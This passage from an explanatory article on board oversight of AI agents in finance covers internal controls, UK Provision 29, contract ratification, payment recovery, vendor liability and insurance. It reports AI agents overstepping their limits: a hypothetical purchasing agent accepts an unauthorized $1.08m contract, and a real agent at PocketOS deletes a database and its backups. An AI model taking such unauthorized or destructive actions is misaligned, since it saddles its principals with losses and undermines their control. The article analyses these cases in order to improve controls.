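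It also matters whether management uses an AI system's output as evidence that a control works, which Emett and his co-authors call "AI reliance". If an AI system matches invoices to orders and a manager approves the matches after looking only at its output, the company is relying on the system. The company then needs to keep the prompt, configuration and model version, and be able to justify its samples. If an accountant repeats the matching on a sample and records what she found, the guidance allows less evidence about the system. FEI (2026), the association of finance executives that helps fund COSO, released its own framework for AI and financial reporting controls in June, so practice is still developing.

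### What Provision 29 adds

Under Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, for financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, the board must declare in the annual report whether the company's material controls were effective at the balance sheet date. The *Provision 29 Mythbuster* from the Financial Reporting Council, the UK regulator responsible for the Code, lists financial, operational, reporting and compliance controls. The board must also explain how it monitored and reviewed the material controls, and describe any that were not working and what it is doing about them.

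Provision 29 is less strict than section 404 in other ways. Companies may depart from the Code if they explain why, and Macfarlanes' *Corporate law update* (2026) reports that 39% of the 100 companies in the FRC's latest review departed from at least one provision. The auditor also doesn't give an opinion on the declaration. According to Mondaq's *New Corporate Governance Code Controls Requirements*, the auditor reads it and considers whether it conflicts with the accounts or the audit findings.

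The Code leaves each board to decide which controls are material. According to Mondaq's summary, the FRC suggests that these could include controls over risks to the business model or solvency, over reporting that investors rely on, over fraud and over critical IT. If the hypothetical manufacturer were listed in London, its daily cap would be a strong candidate for a material control, but the $5,000 threshold for a buyer's review would probably not qualify.

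| Control at the hypothetical manufacturer | Within section 404? | Material under Provision 29? |
|---|---|---|
| Daily cap on unreviewed orders | Usually not, if the company records every order correctly | Probably, because of the size of the possible loss |
| Finding and recording promised refunds at year-end | Yes | Probably, as a reporting control |
| Release of bank payments by a second person | Yes, if theft could cause a material error in the accounts | Yes, as a fraud control |
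| AI matching of invoices that managers rely on | Yes, if the amounts are material | Probably, for the same reason |
| Check that the agent's suppliers are not under sanctions | Usually not | Possibly, as a compliance control |
| Block on office assistants' $500 subscriptions | No | No |

The answers depend on the amounts, and a smaller company might reach different answers. Most of the first declarations will not appear until 2027. The FRC's *Overview of the Corporate Governance Code 2024* found that in 2023 only 27 of 100 companies covered all their material controls in their reporting.

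A board may worry that publishing its limits would help a dishonest supplier stay below them. In a note on cyber security, the FRC tells companies to leave commercially sensitive information out of the declaration, and a board should be able to leave out a $5,000 threshold for the same reason. The FRC also accepts that the declaration is not a guarantee and that an effective control doesn't eliminate a risk.

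Both regimes cover the controls on a single date, which works poorly for an AI agent. If a manager raises the ordering limit by mistake in June and someone restores it in July, the year-end statement can still be clean. The manufacturer's provider replaced the agent's model on 14 December, so a declaration at 31 December would be based on about two weeks of experience with the new model. The quarterly report gives directors a list of the incidents and changes that the annual statement leaves out.

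### What the older frameworks miss

COSO's and ISO's general frameworks are broad enough to include AI agents, but companies apply them with habits formed around employees and ordinary software, and an agent is neither. Under COSO's 2013 principles, a company should hire competent people and hold them to account, while its technology controls depend on a tested program continuing to do what it did in the test. *Does Your AI Need a Boss?*, by Chandrasekhar, Gesser and other lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, proposes adapting the controls that companies use for employees. Under this proposal, a company would separate what an agent can access from what it has authority to do, test it under pressure, and restrict, retrain, suspend or decommission it if it exceeds that authority. This works well for limits and supervision but less well for deterrence, because suspending an agent protects the company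 without making the next agent more careful.

Emett and his co-authors suggest that the definition of a "control failure" may also have to change, from pass or fail to a range of acceptable error. That is sensible for reading invoices, where 99% accuracy may be better than a tired clerk's. But a board should not accept a range of error for a spending cap, which is ordinary software with a fixed rule. If even one order gets past the cap, someone has to fix the fault.

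The yearly cycle of testing is harder to adapt. The 2013 framework tells companies to assess significant changes, and COSO's new guidance calls for this before a change takes effect, including changes by a provider. But a company can only assess changes it knows about. The Gulf News opinion article *The hidden risk of AI agents* argues that an out-of-date pass is more dangerous than a fail, because a fail draws attention and people move on after a pass. It also cites a survey of more than 800 risk and technology leaders, in which 34% said their organisations kept a formal inventory of AI models. The author's side commissioned the survey, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Still, a company without an inventory cannot know which test results a model update has made obsolete.

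The most serious gap is that an agent can work in several processes at once, while companies usually record risks and duties one process at a time. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes a May incident at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses. An AI agent on a routine task ran into mismatched credentials and deleted the company's production database and its backups. An ordinary risk register would list the backups as the control against data loss, but they were not an independent control because the same agent could reach both them and the database.

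Segregation of duties can fail in the same way. Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing department lets the agent raise orders, the warehouse lets it record deliveries to save typing, and accounts payable lets it match invoices. Each department's own table of permissions shows the agent with one harmless permission. But the second person who releases the payment would see an order, a delivery record and an invoice that all agree, even if the supplier never sent anything.

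The reconciliation described earlier, which starts from each AI system and checks its credentials, would reveal the combination if it covers every department's systems. Internal audit should repeat it whenever a department gives the agent a new permission.

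## What to do when a commitment has gone through unreviewed

Even good controls sometimes fail, and a company's response in the next few hours can determine whether it owes the money. A case at the hypothetical manufacturer, with invented figures, shows how.

On 1 March 2027 the IT department gives the purchasing agent a login for a bearing supplier's website so it can look up delivery dates. Nobody tests this access because nobody thinks of it as a new tool. On 9 March the website offers to fix the current price for three years if the customer buys $30,000 of bearings a month. The agent, which has instructions to keep prices down, clicks "accept". The contract is worth $1.08m ($30,000 × 36), but it bypasses the ordering software, where the limits are.

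The first delivery arrives on 1 April. On Monday 5 April, an accounts payable clerk opens an invoice for $30,000. She could easily have paid it, because the amount is not far above the agent's $25,000 limit for a single order and the company pays this supplier every week. But the invoice has no purchase order number, so at 9:10 she asks the purchasing director about it, and he has never heard of the contract.

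### The first day

1. **Stop the agent and withdraw its credentials.** A buyer presses the stop button, which disables the agent's login in the ordering software. The login for the supplier's website still works, because it belongs to the supplier's system. The IT department changes the password and asks the supplier to close the account.
2. **Preserve the records.** The IT department switches off automatic deletion and copies the agent's instructions, model version, settings and logs. The agent's provider may hold other logs, so the purchasing director asks for them in writing the same day. Nobody relies on the agent's own explanation, because anything it writes now is new text and not a record of 9 March.
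3. **Find every similar commitment.** The search follows the route and ignores the amount. The purchasing director lists everything the agent did with that login, then checks the other outside websites where it has one. At a second supplier, it has accepted a priority delivery plan at $600 a month for at least a year, which adds $7,200.
4. **Take legal advice.** The general counsel finds out which law governs each contract, whether it has a cancellation period and how the company must give notice. If she directs the rest of the investigation, some of the findings may also stay confidential in a lawsuit.
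5. **Decide whether to contest, renegotiate or accept each commitment.** The company does not have to treat the two contracts alike.

The plant has already used $4,000 worth of the bearings from the first delivery. At 10:00 the purchasing director tells the warehouse to set aside the remaining $26,000 worth.

### How silence can bind the company

Since January, every purchase order from the manufacturer has carried a notice that its AI agent may only order stock parts worth up to $25,000, for delivery within 90 days. The supplier therefore had reason to know that the agent had no authority to agree to a three-year contract, and the manufacturer can raise that lack of authority as a defence. It can lose the defence if it ratifies the contract.

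DeMott's *Ratification* defines ratification as a principal's assent to be bound by an earlier act that it had not authorized. Ratification is retroactive, so the company owes as much as if the agent had been authorized on 9 March.

N.C.P.I.-Civil's *516.15 Agency—Ratification* (2019), a model jury instruction in North Carolina, would require the supplier to prove that the agent purported to act for the company, that the company later knew all the material facts, and that it then showed "by word or deed (or even by silence)" that it accepted the deal.

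The company has no duty to investigate, but a jury may find that it knew whatever a person of ordinary intelligence would have worked out. If the invoice was headed "month 1 of 36", such a person would readily see that the commitment ran for three years. Paying the invoice, or using the rest of the bearings, could then look like acceptance of the full term.

The company cannot keep the fixed price without also accepting the 36 months. It also cannot wait to see whether bearings become more expensive before deciding, because its silence counts as ratification unless it rejects the whole agreement within a reasonable time. However, ratifying one act does not ratify a completely different one, so the company can keep paying for its ordinary orders from the same supplier without ratifying this agreement.

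N.C.P.I.-Civil cites a 2018 case in which the court held that a company had ratified contracts after reviewing them through DocuSign, an electronic signature platform, and then receiving the contracted services for several months. Electronic records make ratification easier to prove, since a supplier's website may log when a buyer opened the contract.

Other courts require more. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, another model instruction, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" to approve the act, with full knowledge of the relevant events. A week of silence would probably not meet that test. But courts have inferred ratification from silence more readily when an agent exceeded its powers than when a stranger acted without any, and the purchasing agent did have some powers. A company that has just found the contract cannot be sure which approach a court will take, so it should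 assume that silence will count as ratification.

Ratification may not apply to software at all. The American Law Institute, which publishes the *Restatement of Agency*, reports a Ninth Circuit case about an unauthorized text message in which the court applied a limit on ratifying the acts of someone who was not an agent. An AI system is not an agent in the legal sense either. Still, Venable warns in *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* that an AI agent's unauthorized acts may bind a company that doesn't challenge them. It adds that US courts have not settled the question.

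This doubt does little to help the manufacturer. A court that refused to apply ratification could treat the agent as a tool, making the contract the company's own act from the start, or find that the company had accepted the supplier's offer by its later conduct. In South Africa, where a statute covers contracts made by electronic agents, the consultancy ITLawCo likewise advises that an error does not automatically void a contract and that the company has to flag and correct it promptly.

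### The notice to the supplier

Delay has other costs. By May the supplier may have bought steel for the contract and turned away another customer, which would increase its claim and make a court more sympathetic to it. The general counsel therefore sends a notice on the afternoon of 5 April:

> At 9:10 this morning we learned that on 9 March an automated system used our login on your website to accept an agreement for $30,000 of bearings a month over 36 months. The system had no authority to do this, as the notice on our purchase orders explains, and we do not accept the agreement. Please make no more deliveries under it and buy no materials for it. We are holding $26,000 of bearings from your delivery of 1 April, which you may collect at our expense. We used the other $4,000 worth before we knew of the agreement and will pay for it separately. Neither that payment nor any discussion between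 us means we accept the agreement. Please keep your records of the transaction, confirm by noon tomorrow that you have received this notice, and reply only to me. Our ordinary purchase orders continue as before.

She sends it by email and by the method the contract prescribes. She leaves out any apology for "our mistake" and any theory about why the agent made the commitment, since both might be wrong and the supplier could quote them later.

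Rejecting the contract outright is risky because, if it turns out to be valid, refusing to perform it is a breach, and the supplier can usually claim its losses without waiting for the three years to pass. That risk justifies having a lawyer read the contract before the notice goes out, but not a fortnight's delay. If she needs another day, she can send a shorter notice that disputes the agent's authority, reserves the company's rights and asks the supplier to hold deliveries.

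### Getting a payment back

The manufacturer had not paid the invoice. If it had, its chances of recovering the money would have depended on how it paid. The table gives the usual position in the US, where ACH is the system that handles most payroll and routine supplier payments. A stablecoin is a digital token designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar.

| Payment | Before it is final | Afterwards |
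|---|---|---|
| Card | The merchant can cancel a pending charge | The card issuer can dispute it, often for up to 120 days, on grounds such as a duplicate charge or goods that never arrived |
| ACH transfer | The bank may be able to remove it from a batch that it has not yet sent | The company can try to reverse a duplicate, a wrong amount or a wrong recipient within five banking days |
| Wire transfer | The bank can cancel it until it carries out the instruction, which may be a matter of minutes | The banks involved have to agree, and in practice the recipient often does too |
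| Instant bank transfer | There is seldom time | The bank can only ask for the money back |
| Stablecoin | There is seldom time | The recipient has to send it back; some issuers can freeze tokens, usually on an order from a court or the authorities |

A freeze does not return the money, and it achieves nothing once the recipient has exchanged the tokens for something else.

Most of these remedies are for fraud or errors in the payment itself. If the agent sent $30,000 to a fraudster, someone should call the bank's fraud desk at once, because the fraudster may empty the account within the hour. If the company paid the right supplier the right amount under a contract it regrets, there is usually no payment error to correct, and taking the money back would not cancel the contract. In that case, the company should pay only what the general counsel has cleared and dispute the rest with the supplier.

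### Contest, renegotiate or accept

The plant uses $20,000 of these bearings a month, so the contract would leave it with a surplus of $10,000 a month, or $360,000 over three years. The purchasing director thinks he could resell the surplus for half its cost.

The general counsel puts the company's chance of winning in court at 60%, because of the notice on the purchase orders. She expects the company would owe about $200,000 in damages if it lost.

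| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Contest | $120,000 in legal fees + 40% × $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Accept | $360,000 of surplus, resold at half price | $180,000 |
| Renegotiate | $15,000 to the supplier + $10,000 in legal fees | $25,000 |

On 16 April the supplier agrees to cancel the contract in return for $15,000 and a new one-year contract at $20,000 a month. The supplier was also facing legal fees, and the new contract lets it keep a customer. An employee with authority signs the new contract, and both sides confirm in writing that the old one has ended.

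If the manufacturer had never told suppliers about the agent's limits, its chance of winning in court might have been 20%, and contesting the commitment would have had an expected cost of $280,000. It would also have had much less to bargain with.

The manufacturer accepts the $7,200 delivery plan because a dispute would cost more. Accepting the plan also counts as ratifying it, so someone with authority should make the decision and record the reason.

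### What the AI supplier will pay

The manufacturer pays $60,000 a year for its purchasing agent, and the finance chief asks whether the supplier should bear some of the cost of the commitment. The contract probably doesn't require it to. According to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), suppliers usually provide the software "as is", disclaim responsibility for its accuracy, exclude lost profits and indirect losses, and cap their total liability at the fees the customer has paid.

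If the manufacturer had kept the three-year contract and lost $180,000 on it, a liability cap of one year's fees would have left it at least $120,000 short, even if its claim succeeded. It would also have had to show that the supplier did something wrong, although the manufacturer's own IT department had provided the login. Clifford Chance adds that the supplier's indemnities are usually narrow and don't cover the agent's actions, so the customer has no clear way to recover the cost of a third-party claim.

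Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms, especially for a bespoke system. The most useful terms may cost the supplier little. Clifford Chance finds that many contracts give the customer no right to see logs, suspend the agent in real time or get the supplier's help with an investigation. The manufacturer needed all three on the morning of 5 April.

A software supplier can promise to reimburse a customer for whatever the two of them agree, so Sharma goes too far when he tells boards that they can't buy an indemnity for a "synthetic actor". He is right that such a promise doesn't change the customer's own liability. The bearing supplier can still sue the manufacturer, whatever the software contract contains.

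### What insurers changed in 2026

General liability insurance, which most companies carry, pays for claims over injury, property damage and certain other harms such as defamation. Even before its new exclusions, it would not ordinarily have paid for an unwanted supply contract. The exclusions matter if an agent's purchase leads to injury, property damage or another harm the insurance would otherwise cover.

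The first generative AI exclusions from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), whose standard wording many US insurers use, took effect in January 2026. ISO's *Exclusion* (2025) for products liability removes cover for bodily injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI. A companion form does the same for personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. Both define generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses, which describes most AI agents. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes a third form that excludes all three kinds of harm, and notes that insurers can choose whether to use any of the forms.

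If the manufacturer's agent buys a substandard part and a product containing it injures someone, an insurer that has added the products form could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI. The manufacturer would answer that it arose out of a bad part. No court appears to have decided how broadly the form's wording applies.

Some insurers use much broader wording. Haynes Boone's *Policyholder Playbook* quotes one policy's exclusion for claims "in any way involving" the insured's use of generative AI, and advises policyholders to negotiate. The National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports "absolute" AI exclusions in some directors and officers policies, which affect the board more directly than anything in general liability policies.

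These exclusions could spread quickly. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it, so the manufacturer has to read its own policies to see which exclusions they contain.

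Older policies may not pay even if they have no AI exclusion. Crime policies cover theft and fraud, but Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI* warns that many don't cover "pure error", such as an AI tool paying the wrong beneficiary. Cyber policies mostly require a security event. The purchasing agent used access that the company had deliberately given it, and Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reports that an agent can cause a loss this way without a security event.

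#### Cover written for agents

In November 2026 the insurer Cowbell announced a policy for small and medium-sized US businesses, on sale from 1 January 2027. It applies when an AI tool exceeds its authorized scope or "acts without required approval", according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). It can cover money that is lost through unapproved actions and not recovered, and usage charges that an agent runs up in a loop. In one of Cowbell's own examples, an accounts payable agent misreads approval statuses and pays for cancelled orders without a person's sign-off. A supplier then goes into liquidation, and the business can't recover all of the money (Bacudo, 2026, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*).

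This is close to the risk that worries a board, but it may still not cover the three-year contract. "Unrecovered funds" suggests money already lost, whereas the manufacturer would receive bearings for the money it owed.

With revenue of $500m, the manufacturer is also too large to be the intended customer. Cowbell sells another policy, Prime One, to companies with revenue between $250m and $1bn, with limits up to $10m. According to its announcement (Cowbell, 2026), the policy covers incidents that involve AI, such as someone using or getting into a company's AI systems without permission. An agent that misuses its own login may or may not qualify, so the finance chief should give her broker the facts of 9 March and ask for a written answer.

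Some providers insure their own agents. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, has announced such a policy. It depends on a certificate for which the agents went through 5,835 technical tests. Customers should ask whether the policy would pay them or only ElevenLabs.

The insurance application needs as much care as the policy. Bacudo reports that Cowbell assesses how a business monitors its AI tools, what authority they have and what controls apply to them. If the manufacturer wrote that a person approves every commitment, the insurer might refuse to pay after the first one that nobody approved. Basing the answers on the exceptions in the finance chief's quarterly report would be much safer. She should also notify insurers on the day an unreviewed commitment is discovered, because many policies require prompt notice, as well as the insurer's consent before the company settles anything.

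### Who has to be told

The board should hear at once if the amount exceeds its limit, if the agent may have broken the law, or if the event disproves something management has told it. The three-year contract was below the $2m limit, but it disproved what the finance chief had told the board in January. She had given reasonable assurance that AI systems could place no more than $250,000 of orders in 24 hours without review, and the agent has since committed more than four times that amount with one click. She therefore telephones the chair of the audit committee on 5 April. If the $7,200 plan had been the only unreviewed commitment, it could have waited for the quarterly report.

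**The auditor** needs to know whether the accounts could be wrong or a control over financial reporting has a serious weakness. At companies that file reports with the SEC, the chief executive and finance chief must disclose significant weaknesses in such controls to the auditor and the audit committee. The manufacturer's possible loss is well below materiality, but the auditor should still hear about a contract that did not reach finance for almost four weeks, because there could be others.

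Companies have no general duty to report a bad purchase by an AI system to a regulator, but particular rules may require it. In the EU and the UK, a company may have 72 hours to report a breach of personal data. A company that has paid a sanctioned supplier needs legal advice the same day. Banks and other regulated firms have further duties.

The company has to tell **the market** only about large events. A US-listed company generally has four business days to disclose a material contract outside its ordinary business, or a cyber security incident it has judged material. In the UK and the EU, listed companies generally have to publish inside information as soon as possible. Inside information means precise facts that are not public and would probably move the share price significantly. A $1.08m contract for bearings would not significantly move the share price of a company with revenue of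 $500m.

### What the board should ask

After an unreviewed commitment, directors should first find out what kind of failure occurred. Boards usually want to know which limit to lower, but lowering one would not have prevented this contract.

| Question | What would show it | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Was the limit wrong? | The delegation of authority allowed the commitment | The delegation of authority |
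| Was the limit right, but not enforced? | The delegation prohibited it, and the system let it through | The software or the agent's credentials |
| Did a reviewer miss it? | A person approved it | The reviewer's information, time or workload |

The manufacturer had not enforced the agent's limit on the supplier's website. The limit itself was right, since the agent's entry in the delegation of authority ruled out long contracts and minimum purchases. No reviewer was at fault, because none saw the commitment.

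The board should also ask how long the commitment went unnoticed. In this case it was 27 days, but the exposure calculation had assumed that someone would find a fault within two. The agent could have accepted a similar offer on any of those 27 days.

The finance chief proposes three changes, and the board approves them on 19 April. The agent loses its login for the supplier's website, and the supplier emails delivery dates to a buyer instead. The manufacturer's largest suppliers agree in writing that no contract is valid without a number from its ordering software. Nobody may give the agent a login for an outside website, even a login meant only for looking things up, until internal audit has tried to accept an offer with it.

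The agent still has logins for six other websites. On 20 April, with the suppliers' permission, an internal auditor uses each login to try to order a test offer. Five websites reject the order. The sixth accepts it, and the IT department closes that login the same afternoon.
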